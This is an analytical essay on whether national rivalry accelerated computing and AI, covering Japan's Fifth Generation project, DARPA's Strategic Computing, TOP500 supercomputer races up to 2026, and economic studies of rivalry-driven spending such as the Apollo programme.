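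The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, over ten years, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). IBM alone spent nearly seven times that total on research in 1982. The project was therefore small by industry standards, although it alarmed Western governments, and the Japanese companies that knew it best did not think it was worth investing their own money in.

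### What ICOT delivered

ICOT first built a workstation for running logic programs, then linked such workstations into groups, and then produced five different parallel machines. It also wrote a parallel database system, a program that proved mathematical theorems, and experimental software for legal reasoning and biology. In 1989 the hardware was one or two years late. But Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who had worked with the project, concluded at the end that the project had reached its technological goals (Shapiro (1992), in *Report*).

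The machines nevertheless found few users. The designers had expected ordinary processors to reach physical limits soon, leaving parallel computing as the main way to gain speed, but they kept getting faster until the 2000s. Sun workstations and machines with Intel chips, which sold in large numbers and could run any kind of software, overtook ICOT's specialised hardware. A team that spends years designing a special machine has to beat the ordinary machines on sale when it finishes, and those had improved enormously since 1982.

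Logic programs were hard to run in parallel. When a conventional logic program follows a rule that leads nowhere, it goes back and tries another, which is difficult to coordinate across a thousand processors. ICOT's parallel language therefore made the program commit to one option and discard the others. Programs could then run in parallel, but they lost the automatic search for a proof, which was much of the reason for using logic in AI. ICOT had assumed that logic would connect parallel hardware to intelligent software, but it only partly did.

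Foreign researchers evaluated the project in 1992. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged it "an outstanding success", citing the gains from parallel computing and from writing software in logic. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that most foreign researchers praised the vision and considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Shapiro thought the applications had shown that the approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives, partly because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting, without people who needed them. He expected the software to fall out of use without further support.

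These evaluators had reasons to favor the project. Bibel had shared its vision of logic since meeting one of its leaders in 1979, Tick had worked at ICOT for a year, and Shapiro said he believed in the project's direction. Their admissions of its shortcomings are therefore stronger evidence than their praise.

They did not all accept that logic had been the wrong choice. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argued that MITI had no alternative when it made the decision, because neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many numerical connections, were still "a good seven years away". This is a fair defence of the decision in 1982, but a weaker one of keeping to it for ten years. Cusumano reports that by 1987 an American panel had warned that ICOT was not directly addressing neural networks and other promising areas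 of AI. The same panel thought Japanese work on speech, images, translation and expert systems at least matched American work, so the project's narrow focus did not mean Japan was weak in AI as a whole.

### An open project becomes a threat

MITI ran the Fifth Generation project openly. One of its aims was to answer the accusation that Japan exploited foreign research without contributing any of its own. It held international conferences, made its results available abroad and eventually gave the software away. On a visit to ICOT in 1982, Shapiro invented a language that combined logic with parallel processing, which changed the direction of the project's core software. The US National Science Foundation took part in a scheme that sent American researchers to ICOT, and Tick received the scheme's first grant. Japan also invited Britain to join the project.

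This suggests that MITI wanted prestige and a strong position in a future industry. It had commercial reasons to compete with the United States, but there is little sign that fear of an American lead in AI determined how fast it moved. An open project can also help its rivals, because they can use the results without paying.

In Washington, the project was most useful as an argument for funding American computing research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for risky research that might benefit the US military. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university research badly short of money. In the autumn of 1981, as Japan unveiled its plan, he proposed a large programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper.

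Roland and Shiman trace how Kahn's justification for the programme changed from draft to draft. In September 1982 he argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and planned to spend five times as much as the Americans on AI. In the draft of May 1983 the main rival was the Soviet Union. The final plan, from October, called for "new-generation" computers, an echo of the Japanese name. Kahn's technical aims changed much less than his choice of rival, which suggests he wanted the programme first and then looked for the best case for it.

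Congress found competition from Japan the most persuasive argument for the programme. In 1983, Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work DARPA had long supported, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan was about to dominate AI. Feigenbaum gave Congress the same warning and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond. A senior congressional staff member then told Cooper that $50 million was not enough for the programme's first year.

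Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and came back believing that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach, but they still used the threat of Japanese competition to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983, about two years after the Tokyo conference.

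Members of Congress feared Japan's project, but the officials who designed the American programme did not. During the missile race of the 1950s, Soviet leaders had exaggerated their own strength. This time, Americans who wanted funding exaggerated Japan's strength, while Japan was inviting foreigners into its laboratory.

### What DARPA bought for a billion dollars

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the resulting programme, Strategic Computing. The fullest account is by Roland and Shiman, whose history DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. DARPA planned to develop better chips, use them in parallel computers, run AI software on those computers, and build military systems with the software. Cooper insisted on specific military products, partly because he thought Congress would not pay for general research. DARPA chose one product for each of the three main armed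 services.

The army's project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle. It was meant to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, finding its own route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, but existing computers managed only 30 to 40 million. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road in nearly 18 minutes, slower than walking pace. Shadows, patches in the asphalt and sunlight reflecting off pebbles could cause errors in its vision system.

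DARPA then kept adding public demonstrations. The contractor, Martin Marietta, concentrated on passing them and had little time to test new methods from university researchers. One of its road-following programs ran fast enough only because it assumed the ground was flat. DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle. NavLab, a sister project at Carnegie Mellon University, survived, and later work on driverless cars was partly based on it.

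DARPA planned the Pilot's Associate for the air force as a set of five cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The five were to plan missions, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. The project produced some useful components, but DARPA cancelled it before it became the planned assistant.

The navy's project, Battle Management, did better and produced two expert systems that the navy used for planning and analysis. Officers tried early versions on real data at a test site next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and told the developers what to change. The project may have done better partly because planning a fleet's movements mostly involves information that people have already put into words and numbers, while a vehicle has to make sense of raw images.

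DART, a planning tool added late in the programme, also worked. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, the army used it to plan the move of a whole corps from Europe to the Gulf. It cut the planning time from days or weeks to hours. Its supporters say this alone justified everything the programme spent on AI.

The central AI goal was a general-purpose expert system that developers could adapt to any subject. The plan called for a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second. By 1987 a leading expert on such systems was describing the aim as 10,000 rules or more, and DARPA was about to end the main contracts. Developers continued to produce useful expert systems, but they had to build each one for its own task. Computer vision also fell far short of its targets.

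Speech recognition, however, met or exceeded its targets. One commercial system could take dictation at 30 words a minute with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, once it had adapted to the speaker. Much of this progress came from statistical methods, which use recorded speech to estimate how likely a sound is to belong to a word and which words tend to follow each other. Learning from data worked better here than reasoning from written rules did elsewhere in the programme, though few people at the time drew a general conclusion from this.

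Parallel hardware also advanced, but it was poorly suited to the symbolic AI the programme had chosen, a problem Kahn had seen in 1983. Programmers can divide a numerical calculation among processors before it starts because its structure is regular. In symbolic reasoning, each step depends on the result of the last, so the work has to be divided while the program runs. Congress had funded the programme to beat Japan in AI, but DARPA's managers gradually gave up on fitting the machines to AI and looked for more suitable problems, such as large scientific simulations. By the early 1990s they had replaced machine intelligence with "high performance computing" as the goal, and the programme ended up producing supercomputers.

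### Companies, Britain and the European Community

American companies also responded. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of industry leaders that led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC. It opened in 1983 with 19 member companies, which were to do joint research on chips, software and computer design. They invested about $300 million over the next eight years. Foreign competition also led Congress to loosen antitrust law by reducing the damages that such joint ventures could face.

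MCC had trouble getting rival firms to work together. Members disagreed about what to study and did not always send their best people, so by 1988 only about 30 per cent of its researchers came from member firms, as Cusumano reports. MCC is also poor evidence about rivalry between states, because its members would have faced competition from Japanese companies even if MITI had never announced the Fifth Generation project.

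Britain was more clearly responding to the Japanese government. A delegation of officials, academics and business people went to Tokyo in October 1981 to discuss working together. It concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach than to join the project. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then designed the national Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990. It supported about 2,000 researchers on some 200 projects in chips, software engineering, expert systems and human-computer interaction. Because the money was spread so widely, the programme did not depend on logic programming alone, but no project was very large.

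The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, also began in 1984. By 1989 it had spent $1.5 billion on more than 200 projects, according to Cusumano. He found the European efforts less focused than the Japanese ones. Companies proposed much of the work and kept the right to sell the results. Several computer makers adopted one of the products, a shared set of tools for writing software.

Even without Alvey, Strategic Computing, MCC and ESPRIT together cost about $2.8 billion, nearly seven times as much as the Fifth Generation. That ratio overstates the effect of Japan's announcement, because much of the money went to ordinary software and chips, and European companies would have welcomed research subsidies anyway. Still, the episode shows that a modest programme in one country can help start much larger ones elsewhere.

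### Whether the rivalry brought AI forward

The rivalry did release extra money. Strategic Computing added to DARPA's existing computing budget without taking funds from other computer research. It cost more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades, and its average annual budget was at least twice the office's earlier average, ignoring inflation.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to Japan. Kahn already wanted a large programme, and Reagan was raising military spending to compete with the Soviet Union. Roland and Shiman list four causes that came together: Kahn's technical vision, Reagan's defence budget, the Fifth Generation, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They consider it futile to guess what would have happened if one had been missing. Without Japan, DARPA might have started a smaller programme, or the same one with the Soviet Union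 as its justification. But the Soviet Union was also a rival, so knowing what DARPA would have done without Japan would not show what it would have done without any rivalry.

Some of the spending had lasting results. It helped turn massively parallel computers from an unproven idea into working machines, and it gave university researchers equipment they could not otherwise have afforded. Many of the people it supported went on to work in the field, as did the young engineers at ICOT. One of the most successful services let universities design chips and have them made cheaply, but it grew out of a project DARPA had started in 1979, before the Japanese announcement. At most, the rivalry led to its expansion.

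The rivalry's work on parallel computing is only indirectly connected to modern AI, though it may look like the strongest evidence that the rivalry brought modern AI closer. Today's AI runs on massively parallel chips, but these descend mainly from graphics processors that companies developed for video games, not from the machines of ICOT or DARPA. The research of the 1980s did teach programmers a good deal about dividing work among processors, though nobody can say how much time that saved.

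Japan and the United States both failed to reach their AI goals, and more money would probably not have helped. In May 1991 a parallel machine that Intel had built with DARPA's support set a speed record of 8.6 billion operations per second. A single Nvidia H100 has a peak speed about 4,000 times higher, even in 64-bit arithmetic, and developers train leading models on many thousands of these chips. On the computers of the time, the neural networks that now dominate AI would have been far too slow at a useful size, whatever governments had funded.

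The choice of method still mattered. Neural networks rely mostly on regular numerical calculation, which Kahn had said would divide easily among processors, so they suited DARPA's parallel machines better than expert systems did. Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s and influenced Strategic Computing for a time, but faded before the programme ended. DARPA had much of the hardware that neural networks needed, though at far too small a scale, but it had built its central AI plan around expert systems.

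American researchers had believed in rules and symbols long before 1981, and MITI chose logic partly because it was the most respectable option available. Rivalry then made this mistaken bet larger and harder to abandon. In his 1983 plan, Kahn promised logic machines capable of 100 million inferences per second by 1990, the bottom of the Japanese target range. When one state funds a method because a rival chose it, both may spend more on that method than its results justify. A race can also draw skilled people away from less fashionable ideas, which may delay more important discoveries.

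The promises also made results that would have been respectable for ordinary research look like failure, because Congress had paid for intelligent machines within ten years. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems had little prospect of reaching their goals and cut AI funding deeply. Disappointment contributed to the decline in support that AI researchers call an "AI winter", but so did general cuts to reduce the federal deficit, which had already hit the programme in 1986 and 1987. Roland and Shiman conclude that these cuts fell disproportionately on programmes like Strategic Computing because Reagan protected his missile defence programme from them. In this case, rivalry with the Soviet Union took money away from AI. Schwartz's successor restored the AI funding, with more modest aims.

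The disappointment convinced MITI that its method was wrong, but the ministry moved on only after a ten-year project. Its next plan concerned neural networks, and Treleaven remarked that it would read almost the same as the Fifth Generation plan with every mention of logic replaced.

The United States succeeded if its aim was only to stay ahead of Japan. Its lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, although Roland and Shiman give much of the credit to private companies and other programmes. But a country's lead can grow because its rival chose a worse approach, even if the technology comes no closer.

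The Fifth Generation project and the Western response show that rivalry between states does not always bring machine intelligence forward by a useful amount, but one case cannot show how often it does. This case may also be a poor guide to the present, because governments in the 1980s were paying for methods that nobody had shown would work at scale. Companies and governments now mostly buy more computing power for methods that have improved steadily with it, so they are less likely to waste extra money in the same way. They could still waste it if those methods stopped improving and each side kept paying for them because the other did.

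## Supercomputer rankings from Japan's Earth Simulator to China's LineShine

When DARPA ended its Strategic Computing program in 1993, the program had produced supercomputers instead of the intelligent machines DARPA had promised Congress. That June, computer scientists published the first TOP500 list, a public ranking that let governments compare their fastest machines. Japan, the United States and China have all held first place since. The editors have always used the same test, so the list can help show whether computers improved faster when states competed harder.

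The test, called Linpack, times a computer as it solves a very large set of linear equations. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) explain in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that they insisted on measured results because speed estimates were often outlandish and sometimes described machines that did not exist. They never meant the list to guide purchases.

### The Earth Simulator and "Computenik"

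In March 2002 the Japanese government switched on the Earth Simulator, a computer that NEC had built in Yokohama to model the climate and earthquakes. It scored 35.86 teraflops, almost five times as much as the previous leader, the American ASCI White. Dongarra (2002) calculated in *It's a Sign, Not a Race* that it was faster than the next 12 machines combined and provided about a sixth of all the computing power on the list. The computer covered the area of four tennis courts and used 7 megawatts of electricity.

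The Earth Simulator had an old-fashioned design built around 5,120 NEC vector processors, which fetch a whole list of numbers from memory at once and apply the same instruction to all of them. Most American supercomputers instead linked thousands of ordinary processors of the kind businesses bought for their servers. In a simulation, an ordinary processor spends much of its time waiting for data. When the Japanese designers compared the two approaches on a climate model, ordinary processors reached 1 to 7 per cent of their theoretical speed and vector processors about 30 per cent. The finished machine could sustain up to 67 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Supercomputing Resurrected* (2003).

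The magazine reported that Japan had built the machine to understand the climate, not to take bragging rights from the United States, and foreign scientists could apply to use it. Americans still treated it as a defeat. Washington Technology's *Return of the supercomputers* reports that Jack Dongarra, one of the editors of the TOP500, called the uproar "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite Sputnik. An open Japanese project had again alarmed Washington, but this time Japan's machine was ahead.

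The US Energy Department, which runs many of the country's largest computers, reacted within weeks. Its panel of outside experts, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2002), held an "Earth Simulator Rapid Response Meeting" on 15 and 16 May and reported on 31 May. The panel asked for about $150 million a year in new money and warned that talented young people would not join a second-class scientific enterprise. It also acknowledged that the Japanese machine was no surprise, and proposed expanding plans the department had already drawn up on a tight budget. Twenty years earlier, Robert Kahn at DARPA had made similar use of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

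In October Dongarra told the same committee that the Earth Simulator was "a sign, not a race". He thought it showed that American supercomputers, assembled from parts designed for other customers, were badly suited to many important scientific problems. He wanted a ten-year plan for research on chips, software and algorithms, instead of five-year projects whose focus changed every year. He also asked whether the department was relabelling an existing software programme as its response to Japan. Presidential advisers had already recommended a roadmap to a petaflop, or 1,000 teraflops, by 2010, but no agency had taken it up.

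### What the United States bought in response

Alarm over the Earth Simulator led to less new funding than the panel wanted. For 2004 Congress gave the Energy Department's scientific computing programme an extra $30 million, a fifth of the requested increase, for a total of just over $200 million. The president requested almost the same amount for 2005. DARPA awarded contracts worth more than $146 million to Cray, IBM and Sun to develop new kinds of supercomputer. In May 2002 the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee had mentioned that DARPA's programme was already under way, so the Earth Simulator probably did no more than enlarge it, although MIT Technology Review described the programme as a response to the Japanese machine.

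The largest order came from the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, which simulates weapons because the United States no longer tests them underground. In November 2002 it gave IBM a $267 million contract for two computers, ASCI Purple and BlueGene/L. BlueGene/L took first place two years later with 70.7 teraflops and reached 280.6 teraflops by the end of 2005. Before anyone spoke of Computenik, the agency had already planned a machine with the Earth Simulator's peak speed for 2004, so the United States would probably have regained the lead at about the same time anyway.

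The weapons programme did arise from rivalry between states, but over nuclear arms. The first petaflop machine, Roadrunner, also went to a weapons laboratory. It arrived in 2008, two years before the target in the roadmap that nobody had adopted.

### China takes the lead

In November 2010 a Chinese computer led the TOP500 list for the first time. China's National University of Defense Technology designed the machine, Tianhe-1A, which scored 2.57 petaflops. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*, it had 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). Intel and Nvidia are American companies, and they profited from China's lead.

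A month later, President Obama's council of science and technology advisers warned against an arms race in supercomputing. In *Designing a Digital Future*, they argued that competing for the highest speed could be very costly and could divert money from research into fundamentally new kinds of computer. They did not want the United States to fall far behind on tests with practical value, but they saw little national interest in holding first place for its own sake.

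Japan's K computer led the supercomputer rankings in 2011, the American Titan in 2012, and China's Tianhe-2 in 2013. Tianhe-2 ran at 33.9 petaflops, 13 times the speed of Tianhe-1A three years earlier.

In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, saying Chinese centres were using such machines for nuclear weapons work. Chinese engineers replaced the machine's Intel accelerators with their own Matrix-2000s but kept Intel's main processors. This raised its speed to 61.4 petaflops. Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese machine, took first place in 2016 with 93 petaflops, using only Chinese processors.

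Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) conclude in *Reinventing High Performance Computing* that American export controls only strengthened China's determination to develop its own technology. Tianhe-2 fits this conclusion better than TaihuLight. A new processor usually takes several years to design, so Chinese engineers must have been working on TaihuLight's before the ban. China apparently already wanted technological independence, and the ban gave it another reason to pursue it.

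The number of supercomputers each country has gives a misleading picture of this contest. The number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 61 to 37 in the six months to June 2015, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2015), and then jumped to 109 by November. Such swings may partly reflect which owners chose to run the test. In November 2020, China had 212 systems and the United States 113, but TOP500 (2020) put the American machines' combined speed at 669 petaflops and the Chinese machines' at 564.

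Around 2021 China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500, after the United States had blacklisted several Chinese supercomputing organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* links the two events. A country competing only for prestige has little reason to hide a winning machine, so China evidently had other uses for its computers and thought publicity might endanger its access to foreign parts.

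### The exascale machines

The next goal was an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops. The US Energy Department launched its Exascale Computing Initiative in 2016. Reed and colleagues put the cost at about $3.6 billion, half for software and research over seven years and half for three machines at roughly $600 million each. The first of these, Frontier, reached 1.102 exaflops in 2022, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) called it "the first true exascale machine". China may have got there first. According to insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022), by many accounts China already had two exascale systems, one of which had been running for more than a year.

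Japan's Fugaku, which Fujitsu built for the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, had held first place for the two years before Frontier. Engineers designed its processor together with the scientific programs that would run on it. Fugaku scored 442 petaflops in November 2020, about three times the score of the second-ranked machine. Reed and colleagues point out that Japan has no nuclear weapons to simulate, so its government has to justify supercomputers by their benefits to the economy and society.

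European governments pool money for supercomputers through EuroHPC. Its JUPITER machine, in the German town of Jülich, became Europe's first exascale system in November 2025, with a score of 1.000 exaflops. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips, so this spending adds to demand for American chips. Reed and colleagues describe Europe as largely dependent on American suppliers.

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place in June 2026. It uses a Chinese processor with 304 cores (units that can each run their own instructions), and a Chinese network connects its 13.8 million cores. At 2.198 exaflops, it is about 22 per cent faster than El Capitan, the third American exascale machine, but it uses 42 per cent more electricity.

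LineShine returned China to first place in the main TOP500 ranking, but that ranking tests the kind of arithmetic that matters least for AI. LineShine came only fourth on the companion mixed-precision test because it has no accelerators. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives it 7.9227 exaflops on that test, while JUPITER reached 7.9221 with less than half the electricity.

TOP500 (2026) reported that the top ten did not change in November 2026 and that the whole list contained only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Until about 2012, each edition had about 190 new systems. Tom's Hardware attributes the decline mainly to AI data centres, which now take most of the new hardware. Companies and governments are still interested in fast computers but are buying a different kind. The list also misses some new computers because owners do not have to submit them.

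### Whether the contest made computers faster sooner

If rivalry sped up supercomputing, growth should have risen after the shocks of 2002 and 2010, and perhaps again after the chip ban of 2015. The table shows average yearly growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines and in the speed of the machine in 500th place. The 1993 figures come from Dongarra, the 2002 total from KurzweilAI's *TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released* (2002), and the later figures from TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) and the editions for 2015 and 2026.

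| Period | All 500 machines | 500th machine |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2002 | 79 per cent | 91 per cent |
| June 2002 to June 2010 | 86 per cent | 92 per cent |
| June 2010 to June 2015 | 62 per cent | 46 per cent |
| June 2015 to June 2026 | 43 per cent | 29 per cent |

The list's total speed grew slightly faster after the Earth Simulator. At the earlier rate, the list would have reached its June 2010 total about half a year later than it did, or about 14 months later if we leave the Earth Simulator out of the 2002 total. Rivalry can't explain all of this increase, because clusters of cheap, ordinary processors were also spreading and made up most of the new systems by 2004. The 500th machine improved at practically the same rate before and after 2002, so any effect was concentrated near the top of the list.

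Growth then fell, although China and the United States were competing harder. This does not prove that rivalry had no effect, since growth might have fallen further without it. Strohmaier and colleagues date the slowdown to 2008, before China had led the list, so something else must have started it. Missing Chinese machines don't explain the slowdown either. China reportedly kept two machines off the list, but adding two exaflops to the June 2026 total to allow for them would raise growth since 2015 only from 43 to 44 per cent a year.

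The best evidence of acceleration is the record for the fastest machine. Between November 2009 and November 2014, when first place passed between China, Japan and the United States, the speed of the leading machine grew by 81 per cent a year and that of the whole list by 62 per cent, a difference one would expect from a race for prestige. If the record had grown only as fast as the list, it would have reached Tianhe-2's speed about 13 months later than it did.

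Supercomputers took 11 years to go from a teraflop in 1997 to a petaflop in 2008, and the same pace would have produced an exaflop in 2019. Oil IT Journal's *Super Computing 2010 November Meet, New Orleans* (2010) expected one around 2020, and KTH's *Top500 list* (2019) hoped for one in 2021. Frontier arrived in 2022, so going from a petaflop to an exaflop took 14 years, or about 13 if the Chinese reports are right.

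The date when supercomputers reached an exaflop also depends on the test. In June 2020 Fugaku scored 1.4 exaflops in mixed precision, the first benchmark result above an exaflop in any kind of arithmetic. These dates don't show what would have happened without rivalry, because the forecasters already knew that states were competing.

### The limits that rivalry did not remove

Strohmaier and colleagues broke the slowdown into two parts. The speed of each processor chip grew by about 45 per cent a year both before and after 2008. The number of chips in a new machine grew by 29 per cent a year before 2008 but only 7 per cent a year afterwards. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55, which matches the 55 per cent yearly growth they measured for the 500th machine from 2008 to 2015. Supercomputers therefore improved more slowly mainly because buyers were no longer increasing the number of chips as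 quickly.

The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, until the mid-2000s, engineers could shrink transistors and reduce their power use in proportion, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. The two explanations are compatible, because once new chips no longer saved as much power, a machine with many more of them cost far more to run and cool.

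No government could have bought a machine like El Capitan in 2002, whatever its budget, because nobody could make the chips. El Capitan delivers 1.8 exaflops with 30 megawatts. At the Earth Simulator's efficiency, a one-exaflop machine would have needed about 195 gigawatts, roughly the output of 195 large nuclear reactors, so even a government desperate to win could have compensated with more electricity only up to a point.

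Governments did pay for some of the improvement. The US exascale programme spent about $400 million on research with manufacturers to reduce power use and improve reliability and networks. Rivalry may have helped here, if it persuaded Congress to pay. But the chips also depended on factories that now cost almost $10 billion each, and chipmakers could afford those only because they sold to much larger markets.

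Memory is another limit. A second test, HPCG, resembles many scientific simulations more closely than Linpack does, because the computer spends most of its time moving data. Fugaku set a record of 16 petaflops on it in 2020, and LineShine now holds the record with 22. The HPCG record thus rose about 38 per cent while the Linpack record rose fivefold. LineShine's HPCG score is 1 per cent of its Linpack score. If governments buy machines to win the ranking, they may pay for processing speed that scientists can't use because memory can't supply data fast enough.

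Cost has also limited the number of machines. In 2022 Reed and colleagues cited a market forecast that China, Japan, the United States and the European Union might each buy one or two exascale systems a year. More than four years later, the list contains five such systems. Even allowing for unlisted Chinese machines, governments have apparently been less eager for first place than the forecasters expected, or less able to afford it.

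### What supercomputers gave to AI

Scientists began using Nvidia's gaming GPUs for other calculations around 2005, and supercomputers became an early market. A year after Tianhe-1A took the lead, 39 machines on the list used GPUs, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). Supercomputer orders gave Nvidia a reason to develop chips and software for scientists as well as gamers, and national rivalry probably increased those orders. But AI researchers could have managed without the orders for a while, since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks in 2012, was trained on two gaming cards.

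The American exascale programme may have helped AI more directly. Frontier and El Capitan use accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. AMD sells the MI300X, a close relative of El Capitan's chip, to AI companies. The government's orders gave AMD an early customer and experience with very large systems, which may have made it a stronger second supplier. Even without those orders, AMD would have had a strong commercial reason to enter the market once Nvidia's profits from AI became obvious.

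AI companies also need fast networks, because they spread the training of one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Supercomputer builders had faced this problem for decades. InfiniBand, a type of network, connected 182 of the 500 ranked machines in 2020. It now also links the Nvidia H100s in Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system that ranks seventh. Other networks have had less influence, such as Tofu, which Fujitsu designed for its own machines.

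Some of the software methods came from supercomputing too. When many chips train a model together, each one works out how the model should change to fit its own share of the data. In an operation called all-reduce, the chips then add up their results and every chip receives the total. Supercomputer programmers included all-reduce in MPI, a common standard for sending messages between processors, in the 1990s, and AI developers later adapted it. MPI is poor evidence for the benefits of rivalry, however, because researchers and manufacturers from several countries wrote it together so that programs could run on one another's machines.

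The commercial computing industry now mostly influences supercomputing, rather than the reverse. Chipmakers once used supercomputers to show off new technology. But Reed and colleagues note that a government that spends $500 million on a machine every five years has little leverage over suppliers whose cloud customers spend billions every year. By June 2026, 277 of the 500 ranked machines used accelerators, many of them chips that also serve AI companies. Reed and colleagues also describe researchers and chip designers leaving universities and national laboratories for AI companies. Governments that want the fastest supercomputer increasingly have to compete with AI developers for chips and people.

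Supercomputers could bring AI forward if researchers trained important models on them, but they provide little of the world's AI computing capacity. El Capitan is about nine times as fast on the mixed-precision test as on Linpack. If every machine on the November 2026 list ran ten times as fast on the mixed-precision test as on Linpack, all 500 together would match the peak 16-bit speed of about 200,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents, so the list would provide little more than 1 per cent of it. The true share may be a few times higher, because machines rarely reach their peak speed in a test. Even so, if competition doubled the speed of every ranked supercomputer, the computing power available for AI would grow by only a few per cent.

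## Econometric studies of spending driven by rivalry

Economists study research spending in general by comparing industries, places or years that received more money because of a war or a rival power with others that received less. The computing races themselves have no comparison case.

Simply comparing fields that received more government money with fields that received less would be misleading, because governments often fund fields that are already about to advance. If a state doubles its spending on batteries just as chemists are learning to make them cheaply, most of the improvement that follows would have happened anyway. Wars and superpower rivalry increase funding for reasons that have little to do with which technologies are ready to improve. The timing of Sputnik, for example, did not depend on the prospects of American electronics firms, so the research money that followed can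 serve as a rough experiment.

Economists in these studies use rivalry as a source of unexpected funding and measure the effects of that funding. They don't estimate how much a government would have spent without a rival. Most of them also measure productivity rather than when technologies arrive. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, tends to rise when businesses adopt better technology, which may be long after it was invented.

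### The race to the Moon

Rivalry almost certainly drove the spending on the space race. Two months after Sputnik, the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. Congress created the space agency NASA in 1958. In May 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA's budget rose from $744 million that year to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of federal spending. Private companies did most of the work. By 1965 NASA's contractors had about 377,000 people on the programme, eleven times as many as NASA itself.

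Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, asked whether this money made American manufacturing grow. NASA wanted to win, so it hired capable firms that might have prospered anyway. To avoid this selection problem, they defined space technology by Soviet activity, comparing the scientific terms in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme with those in American patents from before 1958. An industry in a given county counted as "space-capable" if its patents were more similar to the reports than the median.

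The rest of the method is a triple comparison, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that after 1958 aircraft and electronics makers grew by 60 per cent in space-capable places and 30 per cent elsewhere, a gap of 30 points. Space-capable places might have been better for business in general, so the economists measure the same gap in other industries, such as furniture. If that gap is 5 points, they attribute the remaining 25 to the space race. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot* applies this method to 86 urban counties and 19 industries, using manufacturing censuses from 1947 to 1992. Before 1958 the space-capable industries grew no faster than the others, which makes it less likely that the method picked out firms that were already growing faster.

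In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both economists, Kantor puts the contractors' gains in employment, output and capital at roughly 35 to 50 per cent. There were no measurable gains in other industries in the same counties or in neighbouring counties. Each dollar of NASA money added about 30 cents to output, a fiscal multiplier of 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending. The 2023 draft had put the multiplier at 1.6, so the estimate evidently depends heavily on how it is calculated.

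The result on productivity did not change between the two versions. The contractors produced more because they had more workers and machines, but they got no more out of each. Productivity gains did not appear later either, as they might have if firms had needed time to learn to use new inventions. The effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much bigger than those in the 1960s and 1970s.

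Kantor interprets the missing spillovers to mean that the Moon programme put together ideas that already existed. In the interview, he says it "just sped up the development of those ideas" and did not necessarily add to knowledge. The 2023 draft cites surveys of space scientists from soon after the landings, which also suggest that NASA's contribution to technology was mostly incremental. But Kantor and Whalley did not estimate how many years earlier anything arrived.

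Spending with a low multiplier can also speed up a technology a great deal. The multiplier measures how much output each dollar adds, and the United States could have reached the Moon decades early while wasting most of the money by that standard. This is probably close to what happened. When Kennedy promised a Moon landing, only one American had been in space, for a few minutes. Eight years later two Americans walked on the Moon, and it's hard to see who would have paid for that by 1969 without competition from the Soviet Union.

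The study could have missed some benefits. It covers only NASA's contractors in manufacturing, which leaves out the money that went to universities and to NASA's own laboratories, where more of the basic research took place. The productivity measure also depends on revenue. If an electronics firm makes its chips twice as good and competition then halves the price of a given level of performance, its revenue per worker may not change. The 2023 draft lists integrated circuits and computer simulation among the technologies that the space race helped advance, so the measure may be weakest for the kind of progress that matters to computing.

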